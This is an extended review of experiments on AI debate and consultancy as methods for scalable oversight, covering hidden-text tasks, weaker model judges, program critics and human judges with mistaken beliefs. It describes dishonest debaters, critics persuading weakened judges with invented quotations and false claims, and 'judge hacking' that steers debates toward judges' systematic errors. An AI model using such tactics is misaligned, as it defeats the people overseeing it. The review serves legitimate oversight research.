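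Quotation checks do not distinguish the successful studies from the others, because Parrish's writers also took their excerpts directly from the text. But the checks are essential when the judge cannot see the story. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and the judge could not tell which was real.

### The objection to consultancy

Roger objects in *Open consultancy* (2024) that the comparisons with consultancy mean little if consultancy is a bad way to use an adviser. Someone who wants an answer has no reason to make an adviser defend a side chosen by a coin toss. Roger would instead train the adviser to choose an answer and justify it as convincingly as possible, and then accept that answer.

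Open consultancy can work with an untrustworthy adviser if the truth is easier to argue for. Suppose a judge would believe the best case for the right answer 80% of the time and the best case for the wrong answer 60% of the time. In ordinary consultancy, where the adviser is assigned each answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is ½(80%) + ½(40%), or 60%. In open consultancy, an adviser trained to convince the judge learns to choose the right answer every time, because defending it convinces the judge more often.

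Roger also gives examples in which open consultancy would beat debate. In one, the judge understands only quotations in Spanish, and the debaters don't know this. The judge recognises the truth in the few debates that involve Spanish texts and guesses in the rest, so accuracy is close to 50%. An open consultant would always tell the truth, in case the judge could read the text. Roger put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating both consultancy and debate on QuALITY, given proper training.

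One of the researchers behind the experiments replied that they had never meant consultancy as a practical method. They wanted to measure how much a judge learns from each kind of conversation, and starting from even odds keeps the adviser's own accuracy from inflating the judge's score. The researcher added that a model trained through debate would also learn to choose the answer it could best defend, so the fair comparison was between open consultancy and an equally open form of debate. Roger accepted this point and agreed that ordinary consultancy is useful to researchers trying to get debate to work.

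Khan objected to the premise. A lone adviser can give a non-expert a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or one that it is irrational, and the judge may accept either. A debate makes the judge compare the two arguments. If the false argument is more convincing, an adviser free to choose its side will lie every time, whereas the coin toss makes it tell the truth on half of the questions. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better with very capable AI systems, but thought only experiments could show when the difference begins to matter.

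The experiments give Roger some support. Dishonest human consultants convinced the judge 40% of the time, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest ones succeeded about 88% of the time. A consultant who wanted to be believed would therefore have done better, on average, by arguing for the truth. But selecting for persuasiveness narrowed this advantage in the study by Khan and colleagues. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that AI advisers were equally persuasive about truths and falsehoods when people had little confidence in their own view. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. A judge who needs a debate usually lacks that confidence, so the premise is least secure in the cases where open consultancy would have to rely on it.

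*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal by including double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant responds to the other. On easy QuALITY questions, a model judge scored 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both sets, and at least half of that gain came from hearing a second side. Rebuttal added 0.3 points on the easy questions and 3.7 on the hard ones.

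### What a hidden-text task tests

The theorems concern questions that the judge cannot answer even with all the evidence in view. The judges in these experiments could have answered most of the questions by reading the story, and had difficulty only because the researchers withheld it. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% with the text and 76% without it, after a debate. A person would need perhaps twenty minutes to read the 5,000 words, and the researchers chose questions that careful readers get right.

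A quotation can then serve as a short proof. Like a proof in NP, it may take a long search to find but only seconds to check. One question in the two-turn study asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. One debater quotes the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

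An opponent helps when no quotation can prove a claim. For example, the debater defending the right answer also says that the story never mentions bounty hunters. If that were false, the other debater could quote the passage that mentions them. Their failure to do so is evidence for the claim, and a lone adviser cannot provide it. This is a real example of the logic of debate, but it takes only one claim and one reply, not the long exchanges behind the PSPACE theorem.

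Some answers depend on more than one passage. *SCROLLS* gives an example that requires combining four passages spread across the story. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in about a quarter of the debates that misled human judges. The judge has to do some reasoning in these cases, but it is the ordinary reasoning that reading a story requires, and the judges were no worse at it than the debaters.

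Debate therefore mainly reduces how much the judge has to read, so the work on debate query complexity is the closest part of the theory. In a typical human debate from the 2023 study, the debaters wrote about 3,600 characters, including about 1,000 characters of quotations, so the judge read roughly an eighth as much text as the story contained. This reduction is useful, but the judge still read far more than the handful of bits in the theorem. Because the stories were all of similar length, these experiments can't show whether the amount of reading grows as slowly with the length of the evidence as the theorem predicts.

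Hidden-text tasks also make some of the theorem's other conditions easier to meet. A debater who suspects a false claim about a short story can reread the story and look for the contradiction, so the honest side rarely lacks the computing power to find a flaw. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, but a 5,000-word text offers little room for them. The software verifies quotations, so the judge can trust that they are genuine. But the rules don't require the dispute to narrow to a single step. Khan and colleagues point out that their judges weighed the whole transcript, whereas in the 2018 proposal the judge decides only the last point in dispute.

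The researchers knew that hidden text was a substitute for a gap in capability. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes most earlier debate experiments as using a gap in information to simulate one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that results without hidden information are mixed. Khan and colleagues turned to QuALITY after debate failed to raise accuracy when the judge could see everything.

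Valentine, who worked on that study, gave those failures little weight because the team had tried for only a few weeks and had not trained the models. In a comment, Valentine called hidden information "a pretty good setup for this now" but wanted to see GPT-5 models debate before a GPT-4 judge that had the same information as the debaters. If the debates did not help GPT-4 on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, Valentine would count that as evidence against debate.

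## Weaker model judges who see the whole problem

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had run an early version of the test Valentine had in mind, with language models in every role. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Debate did much worse than it had in experiments that hid a story from the judge.

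### Nine tasks and four judges

The experiment covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, and every question had one right and one wrong answer. Three were hidden-text tasks, including QuALITY. In the other six, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. One of these, PrOntoQA, tests chains of simple deductions by listing premises, such as that Fae is a cat, and asking whether a conclusion about Fae follows. The right answer comes with a correct chain of reasoning, and the wrong answer comes with a copy of that chain in which a program has negated the statements. The other five tasks included school mathematics, graduate-level science and questions about images.

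Debates ran for three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. For each turn, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive.

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when answering alone without the text. All of them did best when they read the text themselves. On the visible-text tasks, debate also beat consultancy but was hardly better than having the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and the other two judges did worse. On the image task, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could serve as judge, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

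Kenton, Siegel and colleagues give most weight to the results from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. That weighting is reasonable, but only one of the four judges showed a positive result. If debate had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

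The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The errors in the 12 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common falsehoods, were more varied: six resulted from an ambiguous question and only two from clearly poor arguments by the honest debater. So in PrOntoQA, the task that most resembles a formal proof, the debaters often did their job, but the judge failed at a step it was capable of. The researchers suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions, and that some training in judging debates would help.

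### When the adviser picks its side

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used the same transcripts to test open consultancy, keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For open debate, they treated the debater defending that answer as the protagonist. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the visible-text questions and 71% of the image questions.

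In open consultancy, judges sided with the adviser about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught many more of the protagonist's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. On the visible text tasks, the strongest judge was about as accurate after open debate as after open consultancy, while the weaker judges were less accurate after open debate.

When an adviser is usually right, it is hard for an opponent to improve the judge's overall accuracy. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, the judge must gain more than five percentage points of accuracy on the adviser's wrong answers to offset each point it loses on the correct ones. But overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for training, because a judge that approves whatever the adviser believes also rewards the adviser's mistakes.

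### A critic for programs and puzzles

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates about programming and reasoning problems. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the proposed answers did at least as well as judges who saw a debate or a consultancy. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible.

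Faulty answer keys caused part of the trouble. One programming task requires a series of dates that includes both ends of the range. For 1 to 10 January that means ten dates, and both debaters wrote programs that produced ten. The judge approved them, but the test required nine. Elasky and colleagues later had AI models review all 1,140 tasks in this collection, and the models found at least one problem in 646. Such faults hurt debate more than consultancy, because a critic can truthfully predict that a correct program will fail a bad test. Other collections had become too easy. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists four on which the models already scored as high as the accuracy of the labels allowed.

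For their main study, published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. They compare this setup with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

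They scored the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because most of the solutions were correct and a judge could score well on accuracy by approving everything. F1 for a label is 2*h*/(2*h* + *f* + *m*), where *h* is the number of times the judge applies the label correctly, *f* the number of times it applies it wrongly, and *m* the number of times it wrongly omits it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves them all is 75% accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. A judge that approves 70 of the 75 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones is 85% accurate and has a macro-F1 of about 0.78.

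| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate over open consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 |
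| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. The samples for the last two pairs were large enough to rule out gains of more than about three to five points, but not smaller gains.

The gains came mainly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini, the judge approved a wrong solution on 18.3% of all puzzles after a consultancy and on 8.3% after a debate. A consultant's explanation helps the judge recognise a correct solution, but it also makes a wrong one more convincing. Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect as adding a critic. In a trial with the two Qwen pairs, a second, independent consultant did not significantly improve one judge's performance and made the other's worse.

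### What the critic and the judge each need

Neither the judge's solving ability nor the gap in ability within a pair predicts which pairs gained. The judges that solved the most and the fewest problems alone both gained, and the larger Qwen pair gained 14 points despite having the smallest gap.

Elasky and colleagues found that each model's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better predicted which pairs gained. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at this than the judge was when the judge saw only the proposed solution. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, so its critiques could add little.

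The judge also has to check the critic's claims. One programming problem requires a tree (a set of points that branch out from a root) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. With three points, the total is at least 5, but the proposer's program accepted smaller totals. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum. The judge recalculated the minimum, wrote its own small test case, and found that the program failed.

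In another debate, the gpt-oss critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of the transcripts to see how common such behaviour was. In the three pairs that gained, judges did some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. It treated the criticism as one more opinion to summarise. These rates depend on a single AI reviewer whose labels no person has checked, but small labelling errors could not explain so large a drop. Some weaker model judges also failed to benefit from debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models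 Do Not*, a study of judges with mistaken prior beliefs.

Judges can make mistakes when checking. In one debate, the proposer and the critic rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the larger Qwen pair's judge rejected it, citing a nonexistent bug that the line above the supposed error plainly prevents. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The two studies are compatible if reasoning helps only judges that are good enough at it.

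A critic helps less when the judge is stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with the debaters' own model, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score after debate hardly changed, but the score after consultancy rose from about 69 to about 81. With a critic, the weaker judge had scored 83, so in this case adding a critic helped slightly more than upgrading the judge.

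Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they call their explanation a hypothesis well supported within their experiments rather than an established law. This caution is justified because a property unrelated to debate would still have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two, and the researchers considered several properties. The same two pairs had both the weak critics and the unquestioning judges, so it is unclear from the data whether either problem alone would have removed the benefit.

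### A critic with no side to defend

In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, but a judge that copied the critic's verdict would also have scored that close. Unlike in the zero-sum game of the 2018 proposal, the critic could choose its side, and the instructions told both participants that they could win together if the solution was correct and the critic said so.

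A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that the format sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and that research on scalable oversight ought to test the adversarial case. The researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial and hoped to test zero-sum debate as well, though they expected it to be expensive. The study therefore provides only limited evidence about dishonest debaters. Critics sometimes made up flaws, but nobody rewarded them for it, and a judge that learns to rely on an honest critic may be easily misled by a dishonest one.

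Getting models to argue the dishonest side well is hard. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to create a large ability gap by having people who had never programmed judge which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

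In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned models fixed sides on expert-level questions well beyond their judges' ability. They selected questions on which two strong models disagreed and at least one was right. After a standard debate, judges chose the correct answer 49.2% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two at random. When the models could instead look for the point on which they disagreed and change their positions, judge accuracy rose to 62.1%.

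The alternative does not address the problem that debate is meant to solve. If the two models agree, the judge can hardly do better than accept their answer, so the result depends on how well the models find the truth together. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly and acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for both methods. The 49.2% is still a reason for caution about debate, because these judges could see the question and the arguments and apparently gained nothing from them.

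### Widening the gap

If debate is to supervise systems far more capable than the judge, the trend as the capability gap grows matters more than the result for one pair of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this trend in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using 13 models as debaters and judges. They measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and a gap of 400 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

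Their debates lasted three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four datasets that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had also used. Two were hidden-text tasks, QuALITY and a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The other two, TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, had no hidden text. More capable judges were right more often on every dataset except the Wikipedia questions. More capable debaters made little difference to judges' accuracy, probably because the same increase in skill helped both sides.

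Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating success at debate to general ability, and used those for TruthfulQA to predict how well a weaker model could oversee a stronger one. They allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The predicted success rate falls as the total gap in ability widens, to 51.7% at 400 points. This is higher than for the three other oversight games in their study. But unlike in those games, a debate judge can be right half the time by guessing, so a rate of 51.7% amounts to almost no useful oversight.

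The prediction is also an extrapolation. The 13 models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap the study could observe was 274 points. The debaters had no training in debate, and the lines behind the prediction are based on only 20 questions. The study gives some reason to expect untrained debate to stop working when the gap is large, but it can't establish how large. It also found no sign that stronger debaters make up for a weaker judge, though the theoretical case gives reason to hope they would.

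### How much one reply can settle

These experiments come closer than the hidden-text studies to the theorem's first condition, that the question is beyond the judge's ability even when it sees all the evidence. Gemini 3 Flash saw each puzzle in full and solved one in eight. But the gap between judge and debaters is modest, because the debaters in that study failed on between a quarter and two-fifths of the problems, and the judge had to assess a solution, which is easier than finding one. Some of the 2024 tasks also tested knowledge more than reasoning. A judge that has never learned a scientific fact is in much the same position as one that cannot read the story, except that no software can confirm what the debaters tell it.

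The researchers also needed tasks with an answer key. A computer can test a program or compare two grids in moments, so checking the answers doesn't require an infeasible computation. The judges failed because they traced programs carelessly or missed a pattern, not because the computation was too long for them, as it is for the judge in the PSPACE theorem.

The second condition, that the debate narrows to a step the judge can check, held in some of the programming debates, though the rules didn't require it. A program is correct if it gives the right output for every permitted input, so the critic can refute a claim of correctness by naming one input on which it fails. The judge then only has to trace what the program does with that input. This is the formula game with two moves, in which Alice chooses a program, Bob chooses an input, and the judge works out the result. Debate with a single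 reply reaches only the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, not PSPACE.

The scoring also worked against narrowing. When the judge has to say whether the final answer is correct, finding a flaw in the reasoning is not enough, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observe that the judge may then have to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than confirming one error and loses some of debate's theoretical advantage.

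Removing the later speeches gives the clearest evidence that these debates did not work as the theorems describe. In the three pairs that gained, Elasky and colleagues found that judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's first response. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. If later exchanges add nothing, the step-by-step narrowing in the theorems probably did not happen. Either the judge could already check the first criticism, or the debaters never used the extra turns to narrow the dispute.

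Both teams point out that they tested models not trained to debate. Untrained debaters may not know how to use a second turn, and a speech that changes no verdicts might still be useful in training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that won. According to a summary by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy in that study, but selecting for better critics added little.

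When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, adding a rebuttal made no difference with their standard judge. It did help when they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for longer, and the proposer's accuracy came close to what it had reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Without a rebuttal, the critic had been persuading the weakened judge with invented quotations and false claims about the problem. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to checking the mathematics. The rebuttal helped because it let the proposer answer a false charge, which takes one more move rather than the theorem's long chain of narrowing moves.

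## Human judges with mistaken prior beliefs

Michael and colleagues hid a story from their judges, most of whom began with no real opinion about the answer. But people who judge a dispute about medicine or technology often already have an opinion, and it may be wrong. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018. The theorems assume that the judge is right about the step where the debate ends, and a judge with a mistaken belief may get that step wrong however well the honest debater argues.

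### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and recruited as judges 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single GPT-4o consultant with an assigned side. The models had reference sources to cite. After three rounds, the judges gave a final verdict.

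Judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% afterwards. In consultancies, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each method had 448 sessions, but all 896 came from the same 68 judges, so they provide less information than 896 independent judgments would.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most. These judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, while skeptics were 4.7 points more accurate. The 4.7-point advantage among skeptics is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about seven points from debate relative to their own first answers. The gap between the groups arose in the consultancies, where mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and skeptics gained 5.

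The skeptics were also only slightly less accurate to begin with. General attitudes to the pandemic poorly predict answers on narrow claims. A strong supporter of masks might, for example, be wrong about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. So although the study tested people with strong opinions, those opinions did not often lead them to wrong answers.

Deference to the AI was a bigger problem than stubbornness. The published counts imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

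*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency among 106 freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. After researching the questions online, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the incorrect ones. In an earlier trial with GPT-3.5, the model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked with it scored 69% and people who also read a short case for each answer scored 73%.

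Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 chatbot experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, people were most accurate when they did not consult the chatbot, and mistakes were more common in longer conversations. This suggests that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it provides no supervision on questions the person knows nothing about.

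In the COVID-19 study, judges' confidence was more accurate after debates than after consultancies, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence was only slightly informative after a debate and misleading after a consultancy.

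Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with AI models instructed to imitate particular demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for model judges without a persona. A model playing a skeptic retains what it learned about the pandemic in training, so its score is weak evidence about real skeptics. That knowledge doesn't explain why the judges with personas did better, since the judges without personas had it too.

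### Technologies that people think do not exist

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published by Carro, Mester and colleagues in October 2026, mistaken beliefs had a much larger effect on judges' first answers. The study covers ten scientific and technical developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, such as that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then wrote ten narrower pairs. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Anyone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose the second.

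Participants first chose between the general statements, which showed whether their background belief was correct or mistaken. They then answered a narrower question, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered the narrower question again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy.

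| Condition | People | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

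(These groups add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than the stated total.)

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .028). It depends on 23 people who changed their minds, 19 towards the right answer and 4 away from it. Of the people who started wrong, 35% switched, compared with 11% of those who started right. Judges who start below 50% could improve by becoming confused and guessing, but the two groups would then switch at about the same rate. After consultancies the rates were similar, with 41% of those who started wrong switching and 44% of those who started right. Consultancies also raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%.

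With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so this condition alone doesn't show that judges were right more often than chance. People in the two discussion conditions also answered after a debate and before any discussion. Including them, 190 of 324 people were right, or 59%, which is better than chance but still leaves about two in five verdicts wrong.

These results also don't establish that people are more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The gap is nine points, and an experiment with 80 to 90 people in each group is likely to detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. Detecting a ten-point gap would take nearly 400 people in each group. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but accuracy in that condition was not significantly above chance.

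The starting rate was low partly because the researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken background beliefs, and removed responses at random when one group was too large. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with correct beliefs and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with mistaken ones, most of whom still chose the wrong answer after hearing both sides. A different mix of judges would therefore have produced a different overall figure.

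Excluding verdicts from less confident judges raised accuracy less than it had in the hidden-text experiments. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 94% in the study by Khan and colleagues. Software verified the quotations in that study, whereas the judges here had to decide which model's account of the facts to believe.

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker AI models as judges. Most of these already answered many questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2, fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though not significantly, and fell from 72% to 48% for the small open model Gemma 3 4B. They also instructed models to hold a mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% before a debate to 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

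The model's instructions were to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. When it kept to the wrong answer, it is therefore hard to tell whether it believed that answer or was only following the first half of the instructions.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it does not

If 70% of people would answer a question correctly, a majority of 11 independent people is right 92% of the time. If most people share a misconception and only 30% would answer correctly, the same majority is right 8% of the time. Adding voters reduces random errors but amplifies systematic ones. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* describes the theorem behind this result, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, as the first of its kind.

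Voting can therefore raise average accuracy and still help a dishonest debater who steers debates towards the judge's errors, as in the formula game. Suppose a debate could end on any of ten questions, and 90% of people are right on each of nine of them, but only 30% are right on the tenth. On average, a single judge is right 84% of the time and a jury of 11 is right 91% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can steer every debate to the tenth question, the single judge is right 30% of the time and the jury 8%.

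Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for cases where people are systematically wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions drawn from some agreed distribution, but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, may mark up to that share of questions as unreliable and replace the human answers with any he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size.

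The weak point is the distribution of questions, because people may be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate to one of those. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters end on, but they would still have to assume how often people are wrong about those questions.

In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without an answer key. Irving suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. He also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lowering it slightly, which he conceded "isn't amazing." Dai also worried that the questions Alice needs answered may be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob can mark every one of them. Alice would then lose even if people had answered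 them all correctly.

### Juries and judge hacking

Winning by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking, and models can learn to do it in training. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of people with different biases might prevent this.

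Diversity matters because a majority of jurors can outvote one juror's mistake. If three jurors are each wrong about a different tenth of the questions, at least two are right about every question, so the majority is always right and a dishonest debater cannot win. If all three are wrong about the same tenth, the majority is no more accurate than a single juror.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by combining answers they had already collected. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority answer. When they weighted votes by confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). With unweighted votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so weighting added only two correct groups.

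Most of that rise comes from the debate. About 59% of the individuals in these experiments were right after a debate. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the unweighted result. Voting also exaggerates the improvement, because it lowers accuracy when individuals are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time.

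The makeup of the group mattered more than the voting. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time in groups where two or three members had the correct background belief, but only 44% of the time where two or three had the mistaken one. This fits the warning that a jury preserves the errors its members share. It doesn't show that a diverse jury would avoid those errors, because the researchers sorted people by one belief per topic and did not look for jurors whose misconceptions differed.

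Their panels of AI models provide some evidence on diversity. When panels of seven different model judges with varied personas discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), while the accuracy of panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority often gave in, even when they were right. The diverse panels varied both model and persona, so either could explain the benefit. The study did not test voting among diverse judges, the arrangement closest to the simple case above.

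Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested models at judging whether answers were correct, and the top judges shared most of their errors. Ten juries of models scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, about the same as the best single judge.

None of these experiments included a debater that searched for the jury's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results concern average accuracy. The argument for juries, however, depends on how well they judge the worst question a dishonest debater could lead them to.

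### A whole debate or a single step

The judges in both human studies gave a verdict on an entire debate, while the theorems require a verdict on the one step where the debate ends. Accuracy on one of these tasks can't be inferred from accuracy on the other. A judge may understand the final step but be swayed by a confident closing statement, or misunderstand that step and still reach the right answer for another reason.

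Even small steps of an argument can be hard to judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments by Saunders and others (2020) in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Errors also accumulate when a person combines many steps. If a claim must pass ten checks and a person does each one correctly 95% of the time, a true claim may have only about a 60% chance of passing them all. Debate should have an advantage here because the judge has to check only the last disputed step.

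For judges with mistaken beliefs, the final question in a debate could be the hardest to decide. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." If this dispute narrowed as the theorems require, it would end at whether working supersonic airliners existed. A judge who knows about Concorde could settle that immediately, but one who believes that no such aircraft ever worked would have to decide the whole debate on the point they have wrong. Without a source to consult, further rounds of argument would not give them a way to check it.

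## Training debaters to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters were language models told to win. But the theorems describe play at equilibrium, where neither side can improve its chances by arguing differently. A model told to win still argues the way it was trained to, and that training mostly rewarded helpful answers. If it loses when defending a wrong answer, it is impossible to tell from the verdict whether the truth is easier to defend or the model is just bad at lying.

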